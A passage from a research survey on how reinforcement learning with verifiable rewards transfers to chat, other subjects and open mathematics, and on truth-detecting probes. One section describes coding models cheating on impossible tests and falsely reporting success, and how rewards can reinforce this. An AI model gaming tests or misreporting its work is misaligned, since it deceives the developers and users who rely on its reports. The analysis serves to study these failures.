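| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

When the prompts are the same and only the reward changes, replacing the verifier with the reward model adds 4.4 points on AlpacaEval for mathematics prompts and 12.7 for web prompts. This is probably because correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways a reader would care about, which gives the reward model little basis for scoring one above another. Answers to web questions can vary more in how well they explain things.

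When all runs use the reward model and only the prompts differ, AlpacaEval rises from 34.3% with mathematics prompts to 47.8% with web questions and 61.2% with chat prompts. The chat run scores 31 points higher than the ordinary mathematics run. About 4 of those points come from switching to the reward model, and 27 from then changing the prompts. The split could be different if the prompts were changed first, but nobody can test this because it would require a verifier for chat prompts.

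Transfer in the opposite direction, from chat to mathematics, was nearly complete. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, but the chat run came within a point of the mathematics run on MATH-500. On AIME, it trailed by the equivalent of about 0.8 problems on a 30-problem exam. Training on a thousand chat prompts was enough to raise the MATH-500 score to 76.4%. Much of the gain probably came from better use of what the model already knew, as with the few worked examples that Hase and colleagues gave their model.

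### What the judge measures

A language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judges the replies on both open-ended benchmarks. For AlpacaEval, it compares the tested model's replies to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, corrected for length. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and uses an older GPT-4 for comparison. The judge compares each pair of replies in both orders.

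A score of 61.2% therefore means that one judge usually preferred the small model's replies to GPT-4 Turbo's, which is weak evidence that they were better. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, the AlpacaEval score fell to 21.9% for the chat run and 8.9% for the mathematics run. The chat run still scored well above the mathematics run, so the ranking of the two runs is more trustworthy than their scores.

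A more serious concern is that the reward model and the judge may both score replies higher for qualities that don't make them better. If both gave higher scores to a confident tone, for example, the chat run would learn to sound confident and the test would count this as an improvement. The chat run wrote longer replies, but length and formatting don't explain its lead on Arena-Hard, which remained after a statistical correction for both (77.0% against 62.8%). Other shared biases could still contribute, and only human readers could rule them out.

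### Learning to reply at all

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, which is 45% of the gain from chat training. This increase may overstate the transfer, since the starting score is low partly because a base model often doesn't reply properly. A model that learns from mathematics problems to answer the question and stop will also do much better in conversation. On Arena-Hard, a quarter of the base model's replies ran on until they hit the length limit, compared with 3% after mathematics training.

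The timing of the gain supports this explanation. After one pass through the mathematics prompts, the model scored 3.0% on AlpacaEval and only 7.3% on HumanEval, which Yin and colleagues attribute mostly to the format of its responses. After five passes, the scores were 27.2% and 81.1%. Ten more passes added less than three points on AlpacaEval, while the chat run rose from 42.4% to 61.2% over the same period.

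A model already trained to reply to users gives a cleaner test. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 20.8% on AlpacaEval and reached 23.3% after training on mathematics with a verifier, compared with 35.1% after chat training. The gain from mathematics was about 17% as large as the gain from chat training, and only 6% as large on Arena-Hard. The Llama model improved by just three points on MATH-500, so there was less progress to carry over to chat. Even so, these figures are probably a better guide than the 45% to what a developer should expect from a model that is already an assistant.

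Developers can combine the two kinds of training. A second Qwen run, trained on mathematics and then on chat, reached 83.2% on MATH-500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. Both scores were better than with either kind alone, although the run also had twice as much training. Its AlpacaEval score was only 48.8%. When chat came first, the mathematics stage lowered AlpacaEval from 61.2% to 52.2% but left Arena-Hard about the same.

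### The price of indirect practice

Weak transfer can be expressed as an exchange rate, meaning the number of checkable problems needed to match one example of the task itself. In a LessWrong discussion in December 2025, Jacob Pfau guessed, without experimental evidence, that the rate is between 3 and 10 for closely related tasks. His example was practising on more olympiad problems to get better at comparing the clarity of two proofs. He noted that the rate isn't constant because of diminishing returns.

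The Qwen runs give a rough comparison for tasks that are less alike. The run on 1,000 chat prompts scored 34.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 29.9% for the run on 5,000 mathematics prompts, and used a quarter as many attempts. This is consistent with a rate of 3 to 10, but only for the first part of the improvement. The mathematics run had almost stopped improving, and General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained on about 230,000 web questions with a verifier, scored only 30.3%. More checkable problems of these kinds therefore seem unlikely to bring the model to 61%, whatever the rate.

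### Better thinking or better answers

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so RLVR might improve the thinking, which the model then turns into a good reply. Li, Pang and Yu (2026), in *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, test how useful the thinking is with a cross-generation test, in which one model thinks about the question and another reads that thinking and writes the answer. If the quality of an answer depends mainly on the thinking, a weak model should answer well after reading a strong model's thinking.

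They tried this with three sizes of Qwen3, all already fully trained as reasoning models. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH and win rates on AlpacaEval for the smallest and largest models.

| Thinking by | Answer by | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.7B | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| 8B | 1.7B | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| 1.7B | 8B | 66.0 | 61.2 |
| 8B | 8B | 83.5 | 67.7 |

On mathematics, using the larger model for the thinking added 15.5 points, and using it for the answer added nothing. On AlpacaEval, using it for the thinking added 10.6 points, and using it for the answer added 15.2. This difference is partly expected, because the thinking on a mathematics problem usually ends with the solution and the answering model only has to copy it, while for a general request it still has to write the reply.

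The experiment doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title. It compares models of different sizes, which differ in much more than their RLVR training, and the larger model's thinking did help on general questions. A direct test would take a single model before and after RLVR on mathematics and swap the thinking between the two versions on general questions.

Li and colleagues did make this kind of before-and-after comparison for training on the general questions themselves, with a reward model. On ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists in many fields, training raised Qwen3-1.7B's average reward by 0.0340. Combining the trained model's thinking with the original model's answering raised it by only 0.0007, while combining the original thinking with the trained answering raised it by 0.0306. They call this thinking stagnation, and suspect that changing the wording of answers is an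 easier way to increase the reward than improving the thinking. The effect was weaker in two other small models. In one, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the trained thinking alone raised the reward by 11%, compared with 16% for the trained answering.

When the same model was trained on mathematics, either the trained thinking or the trained answering alone was enough for most of the gain. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 62.6% with only the trained thinking, to 62.45% with only the trained answering and to 64.2% with both. These figures don't support the paper's claim that thinking accounts for the vast majority of the gain.

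Their remedy, START, has two stages:

1. The model writes its thinking and its answer, and the reward model scores the answer. The update reinforces only the words of the thinking and skips those of the answer.
2. After about 600 steps, ordinary training of both parts begins.

On ExpertQA, the final model beat one with ordinary GRPO training in 59% of comparisons, though its average reward was only slightly higher (0.2201 versus 0.2182). Its thinking also identified the user's needs in 90% of cases, up from 55%. Thinking and answering are less separate than the description suggests, because the same parameters produce both. After the first stage, the trained answering alone raised the average reward by 0.0055, more than the 0.0046 from the trained thinking, even though training had never directly reinforced an answer.

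START needs a reward model for the general questions, so it improves direct training but doesn't extend a verifier to questions it can't check. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* also uses a reward model on chat prompts. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct planned its replies less linearly and more often revised earlier parts of a plan. This is some evidence that thinking doesn't always stagnate under a reward model, but without a swap test it isn't clear how much the new plans improved the replies.

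### Other subjects that have exact answers

Medicine, law and finance are closer to mathematics than conversation is, because their exam questions also have reference answers. Tests on these questions therefore measure only transfer to another subject.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 released models with the models from which each was trained, using 16 sets of questions on mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.87 points in the subjects a model had trained on and lowered it by 3.19 points in other subjects. Changes in those other subjects ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, with a median of about −2.5, and 12 of the 18 models became less accurate.

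Training on mathematics mostly improved performance on code, and vice versa. Accuracy on the knowledge questions hardly changed for models trained on one or both, falling by an average of 0.27 points.

The released models differ in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 40,000 problems each. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge questions. The table gives accuracy in percent on some of the tests.

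| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP (code) | MedQA | LegalBench | FinBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 84.2 | 65.2 | 47.4 | 26.1 | 58.6 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics | 78.9 | 87.1 | 68.9 | 51.4 | 23.3 | 58.5 | 44.7 |
| Code | 70.0 | 84.7 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 22.2 | 59.1 | 47.2 |
| Knowledge | 75.7 | 85.2 | 59.1 | 49.3 | 22.1 | 58.4 | 41.4 |

The mathematics run improved on mathematics and both programming tests. Its legal score stayed the same, and its medical and financial scores fell. Surprisingly, the knowledge run's average training reward rose by 71%, yet its financial score fell more than any other run's and its legal score did not improve. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of knowledge questions. Solutions in mathematics and code follow similar patterns, while a legal question and a medical one may have little in common. If so, the fact that two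 sets of checkable questions both test "knowledge" is not enough to predict transfer between them.

### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

Some of the largest score changes among the released models probably have little to do with reasoning. One model, trained on mathematics and code, fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, where the task is to say whether a table supports a statement. Guessing would get about half right, so a score of 7% suggests that the scoring program couldn't recognise most of the model's answers. The same problem can create apparent gains. Another model's starting version scored 4.3% on TabFact, and its trained version scored 64.7%.

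Hu and colleagues also give larger question sets more weight in their averages, which can change the result. In their main results, Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, which trained on code, loses 23 points outside its subject. But it improved on six of the nine test sets outside code, including a rise from 11% to 80% on GSM8K. Its LegalBench score fell from 62% to 18%, and that set is large enough to outweigh the rest. If every set counted equally, the model would gain about 14 points on average. All three models with the worst average losses had similar drops on LegalBench.

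Such problems don't fully explain the results, because the controlled runs had no collapse of this kind and still showed no general improvement on the knowledge questions. But the score changes in those runs are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. In a second, longer mathematics run, the same model scored 72.6% on MATH-500 after one pass through the data, compared with 87.1% at the same point in the original run.

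### Reinforcement and imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained one version of Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, using correct answers as rewards, and another to imitate a larger model's solutions, both on 47,000 mathematics problems. The table shows percentage accuracy for the imitation run whose solutions included long reasoning.

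| Test | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

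Both versions learned mathematics, but only imitation badly damaged some other abilities. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, while imitation trains it to write like another model. For instance, when asked for a resignation email, the imitation-trained model filled its reasoning with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are better suited to a hard mathematics problem. The reinforcement-trained model's word probabilities also stayed much closer to the original model's.

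The size of the difference is less certain. An accuracy of 2.3% on HaluEval is again far below what guessing should give, so the scorer may have missed many answers inside long reasoning. The imitation run also used a learning rate fifty times as high, and a lower rate might have preserved more.

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index. They first calculate each test's relative gain, which is the change in accuracy divided by the starting accuracy, and average these gains within each group of tests. Then

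transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

A positive index means the other abilities improved along with mathematics. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, the index was 80 on other reasoning tests and 29 on tests that need little reasoning.

Because the index uses relative gains, it depends heavily on tests where the model started with a low score. A rise from 10.7% to 65.4% on ACPBench counts as a gain of 511%, while a rise from 69.2% to 70.0% on IFEval counts as 1%. Without ACPBench, the index for other reasoning would be about 15, and without CoQA the second index would be about 5. The index also divides by the gain on mathematics, so a model that learned little mathematics can score high with small gains elsewhere. This happened with a second imitation run, trained on solutions without long reasoning,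 which has the highest index, 742, although it got worse on two of the four reasoning tests.

They also applied the index to more than 20 released models. On tests that need little reasoning, it was negative for every imitation-trained model in their main comparison and positive for all but one of the reinforcement-trained ones. But seven of the nine imitation-trained models had started as assistants, while every reinforcement-trained one had started as a base model. The controlled experiment is better evidence, because a base model can improve a lot just by learning to reply, whereas an assistant already replies well and can get worse.

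How a developer uses the checkable problems can affect the results even without imitation. In *JudgeRLVR* (2026), a model first learns to judge solutions and then trains to write them. Compared with ordinary RLVR on the same training data, this raised average accuracy by 3.7 points on mathematics and by 4.5 points on tests outside mathematics.

### Size, training length and starting point

Model size explains little of the disagreement. Yin and colleagues repeated their main runs with an 8-billion-parameter model and got the same pattern: it scored 35.6% on AlpacaEval after training on mathematics and 63.6% after training on chat. Among the released models, transfer does not consistently rise or fall with size. However, none of the models in these studies has more than 32 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

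Longer training can make transfer worse. As Hu and colleagues trained longer on mathematics, the gap between mathematics and other subjects grew before levelling off. The FinBench score fell from 52.0% before training to 50.0% after half a pass through the data and 46.9% after two passes. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* tries to prevent such losses by mixing general tasks back into training and giving more weight to those that fall behind. It notes that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model offers limited protection because training applies it only to the current task.

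But training length can't explain why Huan and colleagues found better transfer, since their run covered about 70,000 problems, counting repeats, and the main runs of Hu and colleagues used 40,000. The starting model is a more likely reason. Huan and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B-Base, which could still improve a lot by learning to present its answers. Hu and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from the solutions of a strong reasoning model.

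A low starting score can greatly affect the size of a gain. In another run by Hu and colleagues, training on mathematics alone raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 20.1% to 53.5%. The training can't have taught the model medicine, so it must have made the model better at using or presenting medical knowledge it already had.

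## What the record of leading models shows

Outside researchers can't make such comparisons for the leading models, because the companies that build them publish many results but little about their training methods. Mathematics is the most useful subject to examine, because experts or a proof-checking program can sometimes confirm a solution that nobody had when the company trained its model.

### From final answers to proofs

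By early 2025, the best reasoning models did very well on contests such as the AIME, where every answer is a whole number that a program can check. They were much worse at proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 of these models the problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full written proofs. The best model earned only about a quarter of the points.

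Training on final answers gives a model little practice at writing proofs. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers. The first few sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, so a model can guess the pattern, answer 50² = 2,500 and collect the full reward. An olympiad grader would give that guess few points, because a pattern that holds for the first few cases can fail later. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 41², which is not prime.

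The developers of most of these models hadn't said exactly how they trained them. If the models were rewarded mostly for correct final answers, as was common at the time, the low scores suggest that skill at finding answers carries over poorly to writing proofs, even within the same subject.

The scores improved quickly. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Three former Olympiad winners independently graded its proofs, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues trained with proof graders, later solved five of the same six problems.

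Some of OpenAI's improvement came from giving the model more time to think. One of the researchers told Scientific American that toward the end of the project the team let the model think for much longer, up to hours, and that this "gave surprising gains". A model can therefore get much better at proofs without any change in its training, which makes it harder to tell what the training contributed.

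### Problems that nobody had solved

Graders of an olympiad proof already know how to solve the problem, but in 2026 OpenAI increasingly tried its models on problems without a known solution. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reported progress on ten long-standing problems. It also mentioned that in May an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success.

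In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. The company's AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce a version that a computer could check.

The largest release came on October 6, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. This time OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer say in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. By that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or about 6% of those it tried.

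That success rate would be low for a school test but is remarkable for open research problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription service.

In one of the most important results, the model proved in 199 pages that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, so the result implies that the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by roughly x^(7/8) at most. The proof didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues think it took far more than three hours of computation.

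OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch explained in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is only 0.4%, but one mistake can affect several papers. Another manuscript in the release is about whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new results from the release, and an error in either could invalidate it even if its own 62 pages are correct. The withdrawal rate also includes only errors that people found within a day. OpenAI warns, in notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that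 some results without a computer-checked proof "could have issues".

### What a proof checker confirms

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena. None of the three withdrawn papers had any.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but not that the statement means what the paper's author intended. For instance, according to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement but would reject any proof of it. A formal statement that is accidentally too weak is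 more dangerous, because Lean will accept a valid proof of it, and a reader may think that it proves the stronger theorem in the paper.

A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the paper. This is easy for the result on the zeta function, whose statement takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard library. It is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, which another company's system proved in Lean. The definitions behind that statement take about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully.

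OpenAI's release includes Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, and the code for the remaining theorems is strong evidence that the model can prove results that were new to mathematics.

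Lean also complicates the comparison with problems that nobody can check. A verifier for school arithmetic needs a stored answer, but Lean can check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. A developer could therefore state an open problem in Lean and reward a model only when Lean accepts its proof. The model would be training on a very hard problem with an exact check, even though no human knew the solution.

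### What the companies have disclosed

DeepSeek's account of its proof graders shows that its Olympiad result didn't come from training on final answers alone. OpenAI has disclosed much less. Its 2025 Olympiad team said it used general-purpose reinforcement learning instead of a system designed only for mathematics. When Scientific American asked how the team had trained the model, one researcher answered in general terms that reinforcement learning rewards good behaviour and penalises bad behaviour. The Decoder reported criticism that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the model's architecture, training data or costs.

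For the October results, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announces estimates of the computation used, figures on the problems attempted and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. It doesn't explain how OpenAI trained the model. The prompts are public only for those ten results.

The missing information matters because what we can conclude from the October proofs depends on how OpenAI trained the model. If it rewarded only final answers to easier problems, the proofs would be impressive evidence of transfer to work that the verifier couldn't check. If it rewarded Lean proofs, they would show how far training with an exact check can go. Learned proof graders or feedback from mathematicians could also have produced the ability, and OpenAI may have combined all of these.

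Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, makes a similar point in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026). He argues that the new system could be a step toward general intelligence, or it could be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that has no value outside mathematics. Both are still possible. But his complaint that the failure rate is completely unknown is overstated, since OpenAI gave the approximate number of problems it had tried.

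Testing a model on an open problem doesn't fully rule out pretraining leakage. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on problems related to the Navier–Stokes proof for almost a year with a colleague at Anthropic, and they put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that its model didn't look up user data, but the company didn't answer when he asked again about training. The case shows why an outsider can't assume that a model has never seen unpublished ideas, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on his work.

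### Tasks with no honest solution

Programming has exact checks too, but a model can sometimes pass them without doing the job. The clearest evidence comes from coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Suppose the task is to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, but one of the tests requires the answer 7 for the list 1, 2, 3. A correct function returns 6 and fails. A model can pass only by cheating, for instance by adding a line that returns 7 for that list. A developer wants a correct function and a clear report that the test is wrong.

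Impossible tasks make cheating easy to measure, because any program that passes the tests must have cheated. Bowkis and colleagues cite rates that the companies reported for two models from the first half of 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible tasks without special instructions. GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both, so these aren't current rates. The two rates also measure different behaviours, so they don't show which model is more honest.

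How often a model cheats on impossible tasks is weak evidence of how often it cheats on ordinary ones, where it can usually earn the reward honestly. But Bowkis and colleagues note that cheating seems to get worse as tasks get harder, as one would expect if training rewards only passing a check.

Training on a broken problem, like the one about the list, can teach a model to cheat but not to be honest. Suppose GRPO samples eight attempts, of which seven are honest and fail, and one adds the special line and passes. The group's average reward is 0.125, so the cheating attempt has an advantage of +0.875 and each honest attempt has −0.125. The update makes cheating more likely and all seven honest attempts less likely, including any that pointed out the faulty test. If none of the eight cheats, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

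Hard problems carry a similar risk even when they have a correct solution. Let h be the chance that an attempt passes honestly, and c the chance that it passes by cheating. The share of rewarded attempts that cheated is c/(h + c). The table shows this share when c is 1%.

| Chance of passing honestly | Share of rewarded attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0% | 100% |

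The calculation assumes that cheating is equally easy at every level of difficulty, which won't be exactly true. But it shows how the same tests can mostly reward good programs on easy problems but cheating on hard ones. Lu and colleagues' small model learned to copy probabilities from a table for much the same reason. Easier problems can reduce the risk by giving the model more chances to earn rewards without cheating, as long as training doesn't introduce the hard ones too soon.

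False reports of success have a slightly different explanation. A program that runs tests doesn't evaluate the model's message to the user, so a false claim in that message doesn't lower the model's reward. If people or a reward model score the message without checking the work, a claim that the task is finished may well score higher than an admission of failure, in which case training directly rewards the false claim. Shao and colleagues tried to prevent this in proofs by basing part of the reward on how honestly the model assessed its own work.

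Training on approval can also change which mistakes remain. In a hypothetical set of 100 research reports, 20 contain an obvious error and 10 contain a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 19 of the 30. Further training removes the obvious errors, because reviewers usually penalise them, but leaves the subtle ones. The reports now contain 10 errors instead of 30, but reviewers find only one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this effect in AI safety research, where people might take the lack of visible errors as a sign that a conclusion is sound.

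These calculations show how rewards could produce cheating and false reports, but not whether they did so in Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Both models also learned from human text, which contains many shortcuts and exaggerations, and the published rates don't separate the effects of different stages of training. To find the cause, a company could train copies of one model with and without faulty tests and compare how often they cheat.

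### What can be inferred from released models

The mathematical results show that a language model can solve some problems no person had solved, so its training didn't limit it to repeating known solutions. This makes the pessimistic results from small models less decisive. Yue and colleagues found that RLVR mostly made models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally, but a leading model may start with a much wider range of such problems or gain new abilities from training.

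The October figures don't show how often the model is right when it presents a proof as correct, which matters more for work nobody can check. If the model wrote a confident proof for each of the 4,000 problems and OpenAI discarded most of them as wrong, fewer than one in ten of its confident proofs would have been worth publishing. If it instead reported failure on the 3,600 or so problems without a released result, nearly all of its confident proofs would have been good enough to publish. The number of problems tried and the number of results released are the same in both cases.

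In mathematics, a company can still use the first kind of model, because Lean or an expert can find the good proofs. Without such a check, the same model would be almost useless, since its user couldn't tell which tenth to believe. There is a little evidence for the better case, but it comes from a single problem and an earlier model. OpenAI's model admitted that it had no answer to the hardest problem of the 2025 Olympiad, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

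Experts can't always make up for the lack of an exact check, even in mathematics. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review. At least a couple of the ten had been open for years before the people who set them found solutions. If a company produces hundreds of long proofs in specialised areas, few people may be able to review each one, and they may need months.

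A proof is either valid or invalid, however long it takes to check. The judgements about AI safety that Bowkis and colleagues discuss have no such standard, so success at proofs doesn't show that a model would make those judgements well. OpenAI's researchers hope that general-purpose training will improve reasoning in other subjects. One of them told Scientific American that the tasks involved in more general intelligence "won't be easy to judge as correct or not".

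Released models also can't show how much training on the easy problems contributed. OpenAI hasn't published a floor or a ceiling to compare with the model behind the October results. A useful comparison would be to train two copies of the same model, one only on problems with checkable final answers and the other on proofs as well, and give both the same time to think about the same open problems. If the first copy proved nearly as many theorems as the second, its success would probably be due to transfer from the easier problems.

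## Stress tests, and whether transfer can be confirmed without grades

This comparison is possible because Lean or an expert can grade a proof. For answers that nobody can grade, some researchers hope to use information already in the model. They train a detector on examples simple enough to label correctly, so that it learns to tell true statements from false ones, then apply it to harder claims. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether such detectors still work on problems less tidy than the usual test sets.

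### A detector trained on comparing numbers

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Training the probe sets these weights so that the total is high for true statements and low for false ones, without changing the language model.

Canavan and colleagues trained their probe on a set of number comparisons that Marks and Tegmark (2023) had built for *The Geometry of Truth*. It has 1,980 statements of the form "x is larger than y", such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", which is false. To score a new claim, the model reads it once with a positive answer after it and once with a negative one. The score is

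score = w · (φ⁺ − φ⁻)

Here w is the list of weights, and φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the activations for the two versions. The researchers first subtract each version's average activations, so that the score depends less on the added word and more on the claim.

The harder claims were about GSM8K questions. Each question came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the detector had to judge whether the first was better. In one test, the prompt also included a statement that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random.

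Take the babysitting question, in which Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. Suppose that solution 1 correctly gets $10, solution 2 rounds the time down to half an hour and gets $6, and the professor says 6. The claim that solution 1 is better is true, but the professor's answer counts against it. A simplified detector might combine the two like this:

score = a · t + b · s

Here t is +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 if the professor supports the claim, −1 if the professor contradicts it and 0 if there is no professor. The score on Weng's question is a − b, so the detector is wrong whenever b is larger than a. The number comparisons never mention a professor, so s is 0 throughout training and the labels don't keep b small.

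### When another feature stands out more than truth

The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. The methods included the number-trained probe, probes trained without any labels, and prompting the model directly for a verdict. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and changing its verb tense did so by less than 2.

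A 10-point drop can reflect a lot of deference, because the professor is right half the time. A detector that starts at 80% accuracy falls to 70% if it follows the professor on a third of the questions. Some deference is reasonable for a small model that has to judge a solution without working through it, since real professors are right about school arithmetic far more than half the time. But a developer who wants to go beyond what experts know needs a detector that can disagree with them.

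The methods also failed when the competing feature was a natural part of the text. When the prompt asked whether political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave verdicts that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Hase and colleagues added no competing feature to their exam questions, so their good results don't rule out this problem.

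Earlier work had found the same weakness in detectors trained without labels. One method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a probe that gives a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, with one of them close to 0. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the two probabilities, it minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy this loss perfectly. Let h be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Both terms are then zero, whether h stands for truth or for something irrelevant. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews, many of the probes learned to detect the added word, and their accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance.

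Labels on easy problems are supposed to prevent this, but they can rule out a feature only if it varies across those problems and differs from the truth on some of them.

### What the easy labels leave open

A detector can do well even on the number comparisons without learning truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the wording of the statements, without a language model, and the classifiers labelled 99% of new "larger than" statements correctly. A classifier can do this by learning that a statement is probably true if a big number comes first, but the same rule gives the wrong answer for "smaller than" statements.

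The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of these classifiers with that of the probes Marks and Tegmark trained on two Llama-2 models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |
| City locations | The same with "not" | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
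| City locations, with and without "not" | Spanish translations with "not" | 50 | 96 | 99 |

A probe trained only on "larger than" failed on "smaller than", which is no harder. Training on both removed the shortcut, and the probes then transferred almost perfectly to a different subject. A developer may therefore gain more from easy problems that can't all be solved by the same shortcut than from a larger number of similar ones.

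This remedy has limits. Canavan and colleagues also trained on more of Marks and Tegmark's sets, and in early experiments with the added features, this worked about as well as training on "larger than" alone. The simple statements in those sets don't include a professor who is sometimes wrong either.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar gap. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked well on the others but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Training on every kind, including labelled sycophantic lies, produced a probe that worked on all of them. The model's activations therefore contained the information, but labels on the other kinds of statement weren't enough to find it.

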